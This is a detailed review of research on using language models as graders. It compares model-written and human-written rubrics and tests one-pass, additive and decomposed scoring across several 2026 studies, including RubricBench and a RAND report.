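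People did badly with generated criteria too. On 100 randomly chosen pairs, two human evaluators averaged 92% with the human criteria and 61% with criteria written by Gemini. On the same pairs, Gemini scored 83% with the human criteria and 54% with its own. This is good evidence that the criteria were the main problem, because replacing Gemini with human judges closed only 7 points of the 38-point gap between 54% and 92%.

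The small gains from self-written criteria are less certain than the large gains from human ones. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reran the benchmark with five judges, and self-written criteria made almost no difference on average (57.3%, against 57.4% without criteria). GPT-4o mini scored 56.1% without criteria, 16 points higher than in the original study, although the prompt was nearly identical. Its own criteria now lowered its accuracy to 51.8%. With human criteria, however, GPT-OSS 120B scored 83.1%, close to the original 84.7%.

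### What the generated criteria lacked

Zhang and colleagues compared the lists from five generation methods with the human lists:

| Method | Criteria per question | Human criteria recovered | Generated criteria with no human match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4% | 76.2% |
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4% | 54.1% |
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8% | 68.7% |
| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3% | 74.1% |
| OpenRubric | 15.4 | 47.5% | 72.6% |

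The best method, CheckEval, missed almost half of the human criteria, even though it starts from broad criteria that people wrote.

The last column is the paper's "hallucination rate" for irrelevant or non-binding criteria, but it probably overstates how many are irrelevant. Two criteria matched only if they would accept and reject essentially the same answers, so a slightly vaguer version of a human criterion counted as unmatched. Another model rated how necessary each criterion was and gave the lowest rating, meaning irrelevant or invented, to 17.9% of the generated criteria and 10.1% of the human ones. Most of the unmatched criteria were therefore probably related to the task but too broad, too narrow or not very important.

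Match rates also depend heavily on how researchers define a match. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026) compared generated and expert criteria on HealthBench. Their similarity score, which combines precision and recall, was around 0.5 with one matching prompt and as low as 0.1 with a stricter one.

Generating more criteria didn't improve accuracy. As the number of sampled rubrics rose from 4 to 32, GPT-4o mini's accuracy went from 48.0% to 46.8%, and Gemini 3 Flash's stayed at about 57%. Asking the models to revise their criteria made no consistent difference either. More human criteria did help, raising Gemini's accuracy from 75.4% with two per question to 85.3% with eight. Even two randomly chosen human criteria gave higher accuracy than any number of generated ones tested, presumably because the model leaves out the same requirements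 each time.

One of the benchmark's coding tasks shows how this can reverse a verdict. The user wants Java code that converts any SQL query into a query for MongoDB, a different kind of database. No short program can do this. Answer A provides a partial converter based on text patterns but claims it covers all cases. Answer B explains that full coverage isn't feasible and provides a converter for a stated subset of queries.

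The human criteria require an answer to acknowledge that "all cases" is unrealistic, state which cases it supports and excludes, and implement the supported ones. Only B meets these. The generated criteria require the answer to handle "all cases" and to use a specific parsing library and programming pattern that the user never mentioned. B fails the completeness criterion because it states its limits, while A passes because it claims to be complete, so the judge prefers A. Even a perfectly careful judge would have trouble with this list, because no criterion gives B credit for its warning.

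Much the same happened when a user asked "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" without giving an interest rate. The human criteria favoured the answer that asked for the rate, while the generated criteria favoured one that assumed 3% and calculated the savings.

In the worst category, safety, Gemini 3 Flash chose the right answer on only 25–29% of pairs with its own criteria, well below chance, compared with 89–91% with human criteria. In the paper's example, the right response was a refusal, but the generated criteria checked whether the answer had supplied everything the user asked for. Anyone generating criteria for such questions should probably add a fixed instruction to first consider whether the request is possible, sufficiently specified and safe to fulfil.

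### Errors that remain with human criteria

Even with human-written criteria, the best judges chose wrongly on about 15% of pairs. Some of these errors came from combining the verdicts badly. In one coding task, the criteria required a complete replacement for a function. The judge correctly found that answer B didn't provide one, then chose B anyway because its explanation was better. Another task had two essential requirements, a real NFL quarterback and a screenplay format. The judge marked both answers as failing the NFL requirement, then picked the one that met four of the five criteria.

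Combining the verdicts with a program would have prevented the first error, because the judge's individual verdict was right and only its final choice contradicted it. Preventing the second error requires must-have criteria, since simply counting the verdicts would lead to the same choice.

Sometimes the criteria don't determine which answer is better. In one case, two answers about drinking enough water met every criterion, and the judge broke the tie with a consideration that wasn't on the list. A judge that must name a winner can't avoid this, but in ordinary grading both answers could get full marks.

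Judges also had trouble rejecting both answers. In another error on the SQL instruction, one answer wouldn't compile and the other compiled but left the conversion logic as comments. The judge chose the second because it compiled, even though it failed the criteria about converting queries. Some of the remaining errors may come from the human preferences. Sun and colleagues examined 42 pairs that were misjudged with both their own method and the human criteria, and attributed 18 to matters of taste and 5 to likely labelling mistakes.

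### Why these accuracies don't apply to ordinary grading

Zhang and colleagues selected pairs that would mislead a judge relying on appearance, which is why, without criteria, two judges did worse than guessing. On more typical pairs, judges make fewer errors for criteria to correct, and poor criteria can make their judgments worse. Sun and colleagues also tested GPT-OSS 120B on three broader benchmarks of answer quality. It averaged 87.0% without criteria and 78.5% with its own criteria.

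RubricBench also compares answers in pairs, so a missing criterion changes the outcome only if the two answers differ on it. A list of criteria can also produce the right winner while giving both answers far too many points. RubricBench is therefore strong evidence that generated criteria can omit decisive requirements, but a teacher can't use it to estimate how many marks a generated rubric would add or take away.

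### Learning criteria from preferences

Support Vector Rubrics, a system by Sun and colleagues, chooses criteria for each question from a shared bank of about 1,000 instead of writing a new list. To build the bank, a model reads pairs of answers for which people's preferences are known and proposes criteria that the preferred answer meets better. A small neural network learns to choose criteria based on the question's wording, and training also gives each criterion a weight. The system then finds pairs that it still gets wrong or barely gets right, adds plausible but deliberately flawed answers, and writes new criteria to separate the better answers from the worse ones.

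For a new question, the network selects six criteria before the judge sees any answers. The judge compares the two answers on each criterion, and

margin = Σ (a × w × z)

where a is how strongly the network selects the criterion for this question, w is its learned weight, and z is the judge's comparison, from −1.25 to 1.25. A positive margin means that the first answer wins.

As a judge on RubricBench, GPT-OSS 120B was 59.0% accurate with criteria it wrote itself and 82.8% accurate with a bank of criteria, almost matching the 83.1% it reached with human criteria. Four other judges reached 77.4% to 82.4% with the same bank. Scoring each answer separately instead of comparing the answers gave 79.7% accuracy.

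Several details suggest that better criteria don't fully explain this result. Accuracy fell to 64.3% when all six criteria had equal weight, but was 81.5% with only one criterion per question. Almost a quarter of RubricBench is about code, yet criteria classified as code made up only 32 of roughly 45,700 selections on the benchmark. The system still got 83.4% of the code pairs right, probably not by using criteria that describe good code.

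Overlap between the training data and the test may explain the large gain. The training data included HelpSteer3, one of the datasets RubricBench draws on. Sun and colleagues removed training examples that shared a 13-word sequence with the benchmarks, but this may have missed short or reworded questions. On the three broader benchmarks, the system averaged 87.2%, barely above the 87.0% the same judge scored without criteria. Testing the system on hard pairs from an unrelated source would show whether the gain is real.

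The learned criteria also make different mistakes from the human ones. On 27% of RubricBench pairs, exactly one of the two sets led to the right choice. In one case, a user wanted a self-introduction polished, and the learned criteria favoured a neat list of suggestions over the rewritten text. The bank had no criterion for whether the answer had done the task. Results on safety remained weaker, at 83.8% against 92.5% with human criteria, probably because only 33 criteria in the bank concerned it.

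### Borrowing criteria from similar questions

For each HealthBench question, the system in *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) retrieves the 20 most similar questions and gives their physician-written criteria to Qwen3-14B as examples for writing new criteria. A smaller Qwen model then scores a physician's answer to each of 300 questions, once with the generated criteria and once with the physician-written ones. The table gives the rank correlation between the two sets of scores.

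| Examples given to the model | Correlation with scores from human criteria | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.426 | −0.035 |
| Randomly chosen questions | 0.466 | 0.397 |
| Similar questions | 0.545 | 0.408 |
| (Human criteria) | 1 | 0.366 |

Retrieval also reduced the share of human criteria the model missed, from 56% to 41%, and the share of generated criteria with no human counterpart, from 56% to 42%. But more of the generated criteria repeated one another.

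The average score in the first row is probably negative because the model gave negative points to things a good answer should do. In one question, a woman in labour at a rural health post without a surgery unit asks what to do if there are complications. Without examples, the model wrote five criteria with positive points, totalling 17, and five with negative points, totalling −17. All five negative criteria describe good behaviour, such as "Does not downplay the urgency of complications", so an answer that met all ten criteria would score 17 − 17 = 0.

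With similar questions as examples, only one of the five negative criteria had this fault. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning how to use negative points, which a clearer instruction or a simple check could also teach. Even random examples corrected most of the error in the average score, which supports this explanation. Retrieval still helped, since similar questions raised the correlation further. The new criteria were also more specific about getting the woman to a better-equipped facility, though several of them counted that same advice more than once.

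The correlation uses one answer to each of 300 questions, so it doesn't show whether the generated criteria would correctly rank several answers to the same question.

### Training a model to write criteria

*GenRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write criteria by rewarding agreement among its own lists. The model writes eight lists of criteria for a question. Another model then writes one answer to satisfy each list, and scores every answer against every list. A list earns a high reward if the answer written for it also does well on the other lists. The reasoning is that a narrow list produces a narrow answer, which will fail requirements in the other lists. The model also earns smaller rewards for criteria that separate the answers and don't duplicate each other.

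This signal requires no human labels, but it can't teach the model a requirement that all eight lists omit. If every list for the SQL task wrongly assumed that full coverage was possible, the lists would still agree with each other.

Chen and colleagues tested the generated criteria on 700 questions in medicine, finance, law and research that already had expert criteria. They ranked eight models' answers to each question twice, once by the generated criteria and once by the expert criteria. The average rank correlation between the two was 0.427, 0.453 and 0.457 when the criteria came from trained models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Without special training, GPT-5.2 reached 0.434 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.406. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the correlation was 0.169 before any training, 0.324 after training on about 207,000 question-and-rubric examples, and 0.452 after the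 self-agreement stage.

A small trained model can therefore write criteria about as well as a much larger general one, at least by this measure. The 8-billion-parameter model had a larger advantage in picking the single best answer (38%, against 22% for GPT-5.2), but ties may explain some of the gap. The measures seem to count ties as errors, since DeepSeek-V3.2 had a positive correlation of 0.28 but put only 42% of pairs in the right order. Longer lists produce fewer ties, and the trained models' lists were about twice as long as GPT-5.2's.

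Among the three answers that the expert criteria ranked highest, the correlation fell to 0.209 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.171 for GPT-5.2. Some drop is inevitable because these answers are closer in quality, but the drop means that the generated criteria are much better at finding weak answers than at choosing among good ones.

Skalnes and colleagues found a similar asymmetry by editing answers directly. They took GPT-5.6 Terra's answers to 105 HealthBench questions and had the model make the smallest changes needed to meet every generated criterion. They then measured

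transfer = (expert criteria met after − expert criteria met before) / expert criteria not met before

Editing answers to satisfy criteria generated by Qwen3.8-27B did not raise their scores on the expert criteria. With criteria from Claude Opus 5, the gain was small but statistically significant. Editing answers to fail every generated criterion lowered their scores on the expert criteria substantially, but this is an easier test because failing a whole list probably requires spoiling an answer in obvious ways. A student who revised an essay to satisfy generated criteria like these might get little or no credit from an expert for the changes.

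### Criteria from the differences between answers

In *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the judge writes the criteria after seeing both answers. It follows a general guideline, called a meta-rubric, that covers how to choose and weight criteria and which failures it must not excuse. The judge lists the main differences between the answers, writes criteria about them, and compares the answers on each criterion with a score from −2 to 2. A program then takes the weighted average of the scores. The judge repeats this with the answers in the opposite order, and a preference counts only if the two results agree.

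Jia and colleagues had a model propose edits to the guideline and kept those that improved agreement with about 2,000 human preferences. They tested the parts of the system separately, with Qwen3-235B as the judge. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general preference benchmark, and on a set of Chinese-language preferences.

| Version | RewardBench 2 | Chinese preferences |
|---|---|---|
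| Full system | 90.7 | 82.3 |
| Both answers visible, no list of differences | 88.9 | 80.6 |
| Criteria written from the question alone | 86.2 | 75.5 |
| Each answer scored separately | 86.1 | 76.2 |
| Original, unrefined guideline | 85.4 | 74.6 |

Writing criteria after seeing the answers added 4.5 and 6.8 points over writing them from the question alone. Refining the guideline added slightly more, 5.3 and 7.7 points. The refinement is more useful for grading, because a school could refine a general guideline using marked work and still set each question's criteria before reading any answers.

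### One model as author, judge and candidate

In the BLUEX v2 benchmark, the Brazilian model Sabiá-4 writes the criteria from the official answers, judges the responses, and is also one of the 21 models evaluated. It scored 8.60 out of 10, while the top model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 9.10. Some of the benchmark's authors work for Maritaca AI, which makes Sabiá-4 and provided the credits for running the judge. They disclose both facts and discuss the overlap as a threat to validity.

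Using Sabiá-4 to write the criteria, answer the questions and judge the answers can distort scores. If it overlooks a point when writing the criteria, it may also overlook that point when answering, and lose no marks. It may be lenient with its own answers, as the judges in Krumdick and colleagues' study were. And if it misunderstands one of its own criteria, no other model checks its judgment.

Santos and colleagues argue that the official answers anchor the criteria, which does rule out some of these problems. They had two people check 200 criterion verdicts on answers from five models. The reviewers agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.82, and with Sabiá-4 at 0.69 and 0.64. Sabiá-4's errors were mostly lenient, and the team saw no sign that it favoured any model family.

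However, 200 verdicts across five models is only about 40 per model. If the judge disagrees with people on about 12% of verdicts, the standard error of that rate for a single model is about 5 percentage points. Sabiá-4 was only 0.23 points (2.3 percentage points) behind the models in fourth and fifth place, so the check could easily miss a bias large enough to change the ranking.

The reviewers also applied the criteria that Sabiá-4 had written, so their agreement with the model tests only how it applies those criteria. If the list omitted a requirement, neither the reviewers nor the model would check for it. To test the criteria, reviewers would need to mark some answers directly from the official solutions, without seeing the generated list.

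Judging all 21 models cost about $83, so a second run with a judge from another developer would have been fairly cheap. It would have shown whether Sabiá-4's position depended on judging itself. Someone who knows the subject would still need to check the criteria, since changing the judge would not fix them.

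## Direct comparisons of the scoring methods

The Alcalá study and a larger one from RAND, an American research organisation, each compared several scoring methods on the same human-scored answers. Both recommend one-pass scoring, but both tested separate-criteria scoring in ways that put it at a disadvantage, so the results depend a good deal on how the tests were set up.

### Five methods on 110 short answers

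Ramirez-Garcia and colleagues based their ten questions on an online MIT course about programming in Python. They used Llama 3.1 8B to help write the questions and reference answers. One person selected and checked them, and later graded the students. The 11 students ranged from undergraduates to PhD students.

All three judges were small. One was Llama 3.1 8B itself. Another was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B ("DeepSeek" below), a Llama model of the same size that DeepSeek trained to reason before it answers. The third was JudgeLM-7B, which its developers fine-tuned to judge chatbot answers. JudgeLM ran with its own prompt, and the other two models each ran four methods:

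| Method | Lesson text | Reference answer | Basis for the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM | No | Yes | General instructions about accuracy, relevance and detail |
| Reference-aided | Yes | Yes | General descriptions of the levels 0 to 4 |
| No reference | Yes | No | The same descriptions |
| Additive | Yes | No | Correct (2 points), clear (1), explained (1) |
| Adaptive | Yes | Yes | Levels 0 to 4 that the model wrote for the question |

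The additive judge's prompts, printed in the paper's annexes, did not include the reference answer. The paper's discussion attributes the poor additive results to rigid yes-or-no criteria and doesn't mention the missing reference answer. Additive scoring should therefore be compared with the no-reference method. Adaptive scoring can be compared directly with reference-aided scoring, because the two differ only in their level descriptions.

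| Scores from | Mean | Standard deviation | MAD | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human grader | 2.636 | 1.171 | – | – |
| JudgeLM (73 answers) | 2.822 | 0.653 | – | – |
| Llama, reference-aided | 1.818 | 0.940 | 0.945 | 1.214 |
| Llama, no reference | 1.455 | 0.874 | 1.236 | 1.555 |
| Llama, additive | 1.009 | 0.439 | 1.682 | 1.966 |
| Llama, adaptive | 1.382 | 0.835 | 1.273 | 1.595 |
| DeepSeek, reference-aided | 1.091 | 0.873 | 1.600 | 1.944 |
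| DeepSeek, no reference | 0.855 | 0.811 | 1.818 | 2.119 |
| DeepSeek, additive | 0.218 | 0.882 | 2.564 | 2.828 |
| DeepSeek, adaptive | 0.845 | 0.609 | 1.809 | 2.065 |

JudgeLM accepts only 2,048 tokens of input, so 37 of the 110 answers didn't fit alongside the prompt and reference answer. It gave a score of 3 to 65 of the other 73. Ramirez-Garcia and colleagues reasonably concluded that it wasn't grading the content and left it out of the error comparison.

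Llama and DeepSeek graded harshly with every method, and most harshly with additive scoring. With that method, Llama accepted only 4 of the 110 answers as correct, although the human grader had given 63 of the 110 a 3 or a 4. It accepted 76 as clear and 27 as well explained. Clarity accounted for 76 of the 111 points it awarded and correctness for only 8, so its additive scores mostly measured whether an answer was clearly written. If Llama had accepted those 63 answers as correct, its average would have risen by about 1.07 points, two-thirds of the gap between its average and the human's.

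DeepSeek failed 103 answers on all three criteria, passed 5 on all three, and gave mixed verdicts on only 2. It judged the three criteria in a single call, and the pattern looks like an extreme halo effect. Giving every answer a 0 would have produced a MAD of 2.64 and an RMSE of 2.88, barely worse than DeepSeek's 2.56 and 2.83.

One question asked for the complexity of h(n), a function that sums a number's digits. A student answered O(log₁₀(n)) and explained that n is the number and log₁₀(n) is how many digits it has. The human grader gave this a 4. In the additive test, Llama described the answer as complete and correct in its explanation, but marked it "no" for correct, "no" for clear and "yes" for explained, for a total of 1. DeepSeek rated the same answer nonsensical or unclear and gave it 0.

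One-pass scoring without a reference did no better on this answer. Llama gave it 0, with a comment about a function that finds cube roots, and DeepSeek gave it 1 even though its own explanation arrived at O(log₁₀(n)). (The paper's table of adaptive examples also lists this question, but the judges' comments there are about a different one.)

The prompts asked for the verdicts first and the explanation afterwards, so Llama's favourable explanation came too late to change its verdicts. It isn't clear that explaining first would have helped. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested both orders with a 3-billion-parameter judge and a 20-billion-parameter one. In seven of eight settings, explanations matched verdicts more often when the verdict came first. The verdict-first order also had the highest accuracy in five of the eight, though stronger models,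 not people, supplied the correct labels.

The prompts also told the judges to rely on the lesson text and not on outside knowledge, and this may have done more harm. Without a reference answer, a judge that followed this instruction could reject a correct answer because the lesson didn't state it.

### What the Alcalá errors look like with severity removed

The paper doesn't compare its judges with a simple baseline or report correlations. The following figures aren't in the paper but can be calculated from its tables.

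The human grader gave 32 answers a 4 and 31 a 3. Given the mean and standard deviation, the remaining 47 scores can only be 27 twos, 15 ones and 5 zeros. A program that gave every answer a 3 without reading it would be wrong by one point on 59 answers, by two on 15 and by three on 5. Its errors would total 104 points over 110 answers, for a MAD of 0.945 and an RMSE of √(164/110), or about 1.22.

The best method in the study, Llama with a reference answer, had a MAD of 0.945 and an RMSE of 1.214. Its raw scores were therefore no closer to the human's than a score of 3 for every answer would have been. JudgeLM came close to giving every answer a 3. If it had processed all 110 answers and kept giving 3s, it would have roughly tied for first on both error measures.

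Current judges can also match human labels less often than a baseline that always predicts the same level. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, one set of chatbot answers has human labels on a graded scale, and this baseline matches 60.0% of them. Of three fast, lower-priced judges tested in September 2026, Gemini 3.8 Flash matched 54.6%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 46.8% and GPT-5.6 Luna 39.2%.

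A constant score has no information about which answers are better, though, and Llama's scores do. With b for the average bias, and sⱼ and sₕ for the standard deviations of the judge's and the human's scores (dividing by N), the correlation is

r = (sⱼ² + sₕ² + b² − RMSE²) / (2 × sⱼ × sₕ)

For Llama with a reference answer, this is (0.88 + 1.36 + 0.67 − 1.47) / (2 × 0.94 × 1.17), or about 0.66. The same calculation for all eight combinations gives:

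| Judge and method | Average bias | Scatter | Implied correlation with the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, reference-aided | −0.82 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Llama, no reference | −1.18 | 1.01 | 0.54 |
| Llama, additive | −1.63 | 1.10 | 0.33 |
| Llama, adaptive | −1.25 | 0.99 | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek, reference-aided | −1.55 | 1.18 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek, no reference | −1.78 | 1.15 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek, additive | −2.42 | 1.47 | −0.01 |
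| DeepSeek, adaptive | −1.79 | 1.03 | 0.47 |

The scatter figures compare with an error of 1.17 from giving every student the human average.

The paper's main recommendation holds for Llama, where reference-aided scoring has the smallest error and the highest correlation. But a teacher should correct the scores for severity before using them.

The paper also calls a reference answer vital, but the evidence for this is weaker than the reduction in squared error suggests. About three-quarters of Llama's reduction came from milder scoring, and adding a constant to its scores would have had the same effect. Milder scoring accounts for all of DeepSeek's reduction, and the reference did not change its correlation. Krumdick and colleagues' experiment, which had far more human labels, provides stronger evidence for reference answers.

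Adaptive scoring seems to have worked better than Ramirez-Garcia and colleagues concluded. Both judges were stricter when they used levels written by the models than when they used reference-aided scoring. The researchers plausibly attribute this to levels that demanded everything in the reference. But DeepSeek's adaptive scores had the highest correlation of its four methods, and Llama's were about as good as its scores without a reference.

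Additive scoring is still the worst method for both judges. DeepSeek gave points to seven answers, and the average of the human's scores for them, weighted by those points, was slightly below the overall average (2.58 against 2.64). Different weights wouldn't have fixed Llama's scores either, because its verdict on correctness hardly ever varied.

With 110 answers, a correlation of 0.66 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.54 to 0.75. The real uncertainty is larger because the same 11 students answered every question and one person did all the grading. The differences between 0.66, 0.56 and 0.54 could easily be due to chance, though the gap between 0.66 and 0.33 is less likely to be.

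A judge's severity changes easily with the prompt, the model and the rating scale. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten recent reasoning models on 600 answers to very hard questions, with the correct answer in the prompt. The judges averaged 96.5% accuracy, and the design of the prompt rarely changed that by much. That figure is probably slightly too high, because the labels partly reflect the judges' own majority verdicts. But detailed prompts lowered the share of errors that came from passing wrong answers by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models changed it by up to 56.1 points. When the same models rated the sentiment or toxicity of sentences, changing only the rating scale moved the average bias by as much as 0.93 points out of 6. A comparison of raw errors can therefore favour whichever method matches the grader's severity.

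### RAND's comparison on four datasets

In April 2026 RAND published a broader comparison, *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026). It tested five methods with Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, all of which are well behind current models.

The simplest method is one-pass scoring, which the report calls "single rubric". "List-of-items" scoring is ordinary additive scoring with a separate call for each item.

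In "criteria decomposition", OpenAI's o4-mini splits a general rubric into criteria and subcriteria. The judge grades each subcriterion on a scale, and a program combines the grades with fitted weights. The last two methods change the prompt. In "metaprompting", a model rewrites the rubric in more detail. In the other method, a model uses a tool called DSPy to search automatically for a better prompt.

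The four datasets all had expert or trained human scores:

- PERSUADE: 235 argumentative essays by American school students, with one overall score from 1 to 6.
- HarmBench: chatbot replies to harmful requests. Three people had each labelled a reply as harmful or not, and RAND added up their labels to get a score from 0 to 3.
- BioTAQ: 48 long answers about laboratory biology, written by a small model. Each question has its own expert list of 1 to 22 items, worth one point each.
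- TwistDNA: records of AI agents trying to order DNA sequences, which biologists scored from 0 to 6.

Dev and colleagues used decomposition on the first two datasets and lists of items on the other two, so they never tested the two kinds of separate scoring on the same texts. The errors below are mean absolute errors divided by the length of the scale.

| Judge | Essays, one-pass | Essays, decomposed | Harmful requests, one-pass | Harmful requests, decomposed |
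|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.134 | 0.136 | 0.098 | 0.235 |
| GPT-4o | 0.119 | 0.155 | 0.105 | 0.196 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.128 | 0.142 | 0.114 | 0.218 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.129 | 0.167 | 0.146 | 0.251 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.136 | 0.180 | 0.133 | 0.387 |

| Judge | Biology answers, one-pass | Biology answers, list of items | DNA orders, one-pass | DNA orders, list of items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
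| GPT-4.1 | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.038 | 0.086 |
| GPT-4o | 0.131 | 0.146 | 0.045 | 0.076 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.152 | 0.136 | 0.041 | 0.086 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.175 | 0.148 | 0.105 | 0.131 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.263 | 0.155 | 0.060 | 0.081 |

One-pass scoring had the lower error in 17 of these 20 comparisons. The three exceptions were the smaller, cheaper models scoring biology answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku improved greatly, with its error falling from 0.263 with one-pass scoring to 0.155. The other two improvements were small enough to be chance on 48 answers.

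In the biology results, the choice of judge also mattered much less when judges scored separate items. Errors ranged from 0.120 to 0.263 across judges in one pass, but only from 0.136 to 0.155 with separate items. Dev and colleagues therefore recommend one-pass scoring as the default, and suggest trying separate items with smaller models or long lists of items.

### Why decomposition did badly

The fitted weights are one likely problem with RAND's decomposed rubrics. Human-scored essays were scarce, so GPT-4.1 wrote synthetic ones to match target scores, and o4-mini checked them. RAND chose the weights that gave the smallest error on 85 such texts. Its published essay rubric gave structure and coherence 49% of the weight, critical thinking 28%, evidence 15%, and language and mechanics 8%.

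These weights reflect a model's version of a middling essay, which may not contain the mistakes real students make. GPT-4.1 mini's error with decomposed rubrics was between 0.07 and 0.11 on the synthetic essays, depending on the number of criteria and which model wrote them. Its error on the real essays was 0.142.

The decomposed rubric also added a requirement by asking, in one subcriterion, how well the essay uses evidence "from source texts", although RAND told its human graders that the essay prompts required no outside source. If a judge took this literally and gave a 1 on that subcriterion where the essay deserved a 4, the weighted score would fall by 0.44 points on the six-point scale. RubricBench found this kind of mistake in generated criteria, and someone who knew the assignment could have caught it with a quick check. RAND had a person review the criteria, but the review led to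 no changes.

The method probably didn't suit the labels for harmful requests. A score of 2 means that two of three people called the reply harmful, so middle scores reflect disagreement rather than moderate harm. A reply that all three considered harmless should get exactly 0, but RAND took a weighted average of nine subscores for this dataset, which reaches the bottom of the scale only if every subscore does.

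Rewriting the prompts didn't help much either. Metaprompting made little difference on essays, but raised the error on harmful requests to between 0.436 and 0.524. Dev and colleagues suspect the DSPy prompts were fitted too closely to the synthetic data. The DSPy essay prompt they published has a more basic fault, because it asks for a score from 1 to 4 when the essays are scored from 1 to 6. That may explain much of its error on essays, which reached 0.333 with GPT-4o.

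### RAND's baselines: Prometheus and non-expert graders

RAND's summary says that one-pass scoring reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points, but the baseline was a different judge that also scored in one pass. The 9-point figure comes from comparing the best of the five models with GPT-4.1 nano, a very small model, on DNA orders. The larger figures come from comparisons with Prometheus, an open-weight judge fine-tuned for rubric scoring, on harmful requests. These differences are between models, so they don't show whether one-pass scoring is better than additive or decomposed scoring. The evidence about methods is in the two tables above.

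Prometheus was less accurate than the general models on both essays and harmful requests. On essays, the 7-billion-parameter version was off by about 1.4 points on the six-point scale (an error of 0.286), while the five general models were off by 0.6 to 0.7 points. On harmful requests, the older 13-billion-parameter version had an error of 0.346, compared with 0.098 to 0.146 for the general models. Dev and colleagues attribute these results mainly to the older, weaker models that Prometheus was built on.

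The study also included a small pilot with non-expert human graders. Three administrative assistants each scored 47 different essays after a short training. Three research assistants, with no more than introductory college biology, each scored all 48 biology answers item by item.

| Grader | Essays | Biology answers |
|---|---|---|
| Non-expert people | 0.159 | 0.187 |
| GPT-4.1, one-pass | 0.134 | 0.120 |

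RAND's most cautious estimate is that GPT-4.1 is ahead by 3 percentage points on essays. The lead is statistically significant, but smaller than 3.5 points, which RAND calculated was the smallest difference the pilot could reliably detect.

On biology answers, GPT-4.1 leads the human graders by 5.3 points in a simple comparison. RAND prefers an estimate that adjusts for individual graders, which puts the lead at 1.5 points and isn't statistically significant. The adjusted estimate is hard to interpret because each grader is either a person or a model, so a regression with a separate term for every grader can't also estimate the difference between people and models. The simple comparison is more informative, but it mostly describes the three people who did the grading.

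Each person took about five hours to score 47 essays, at a cost of $300, while GPT-4.1 took ten seconds and cost 19 cents. The experts' scores served as the correct answers in both comparisons, so the pilot can't show whether GPT-4.1 could replace an expert.

### When each method does best

The two studies disagree less than it first seems, because "separate criteria" meant something different in each test:

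| Test | What people scored | Criteria | Weights | Separate criteria compared with one-pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcalá, short answers | Overall, 0–4 | Three general ones | Chosen by the researchers | Worse with both judges |
| RAND, essays | Overall, 1–6 | A model's split of a general rubric | Fitted to synthetic essays | Worse with all five judges, by very little for GPT-4.1 |
| RAND, harmful requests | Three yes-or-no labels, added up | A model's split of a general rubric | Fitted to synthetic replies | Much worse with all five judges |
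| RAND, biology answers | Items on an expert list | The same expert list | One point per item | Better with three smaller judges, worse with two larger ones |
| RAND, DNA orders | Task success, 0–6 | List of items | Equal | Worse with all five judges |

The length of the text being scored doesn't explain the pattern well. Ramirez-Garcia and colleagues expected additive scoring to work better on essays than on short answers, but RAND's decomposed essay scores were no better than its one-pass scores. The DNA records can run to tens of thousands of tokens, and scoring them with a list of items did worse with every judge. Perhaps a judge needs to follow the whole attempt to tell whether a particular step succeeded, though RAND didn't test this.

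A rubric's specificity seems to matter more than its length. To apply "The answer is factually correct", a judge has to work out the correct answer itself, but it can check "states that the number of steps grows with the number of digits" by looking for that statement in the text. Nearly all the successful rubrics in this field use specific criteria like the second one. Dhole and Agichtein found that judges were better at telling good answers from bad ones when they used criteria people had written for each question than when they used coarser criteria or none.

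*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) tested specific criteria on student work in economics and medical education. Across eight tasks, replacing one human rater with a language model didn't lower agreement among the raters on 91 of 103 criteria. Adding up the criterion scores also smoothed out differences between raters. The results for total scores are somewhat optimistic because they use the model that fitted each task best, and the best setup varied by task. The human total was also a sum of criterion scores, as in RAND's biology answers.

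If the human mark is a sum of known items, an additive judge can use the same items and points. If people gave one overall score, someone has to estimate how much each quality counted. RAND's attempt to do this with synthetic essays didn't succeed. RULERS, which estimated the weights from 200 human-scored texts, did much better than one-pass scoring on essays. An additive rubric for an overall grade therefore needs real graded work to set its weights.

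Larger judges can check more items at once. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o scored the biology lists better in one pass, while the smaller models did better with one item at a time. With newer models, the number of calls may matter less. Across 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reached the same main conclusions whether its judges read a whole rubric at once or one criterion at a time. The judges gave a verdict on every criterion in both cases, so the test doesn't compare additive with one-pass scoring.

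A good rubric can also make up for a weaker judge. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), a strong model first turned each exam and its official answers into a rubric. With that rubric, small judges gave the same scores as the most expensive ones, and the choice of judge explained only 0.2% of the variation in scores. Without it, scores rose and the judges agreed less. Nearly all of the rubric's effect came from the official answer. This shows agreement between judges, which could still share mistakes, but it fits the Alcalá results, where the additive judge had general criteria and no official answer.

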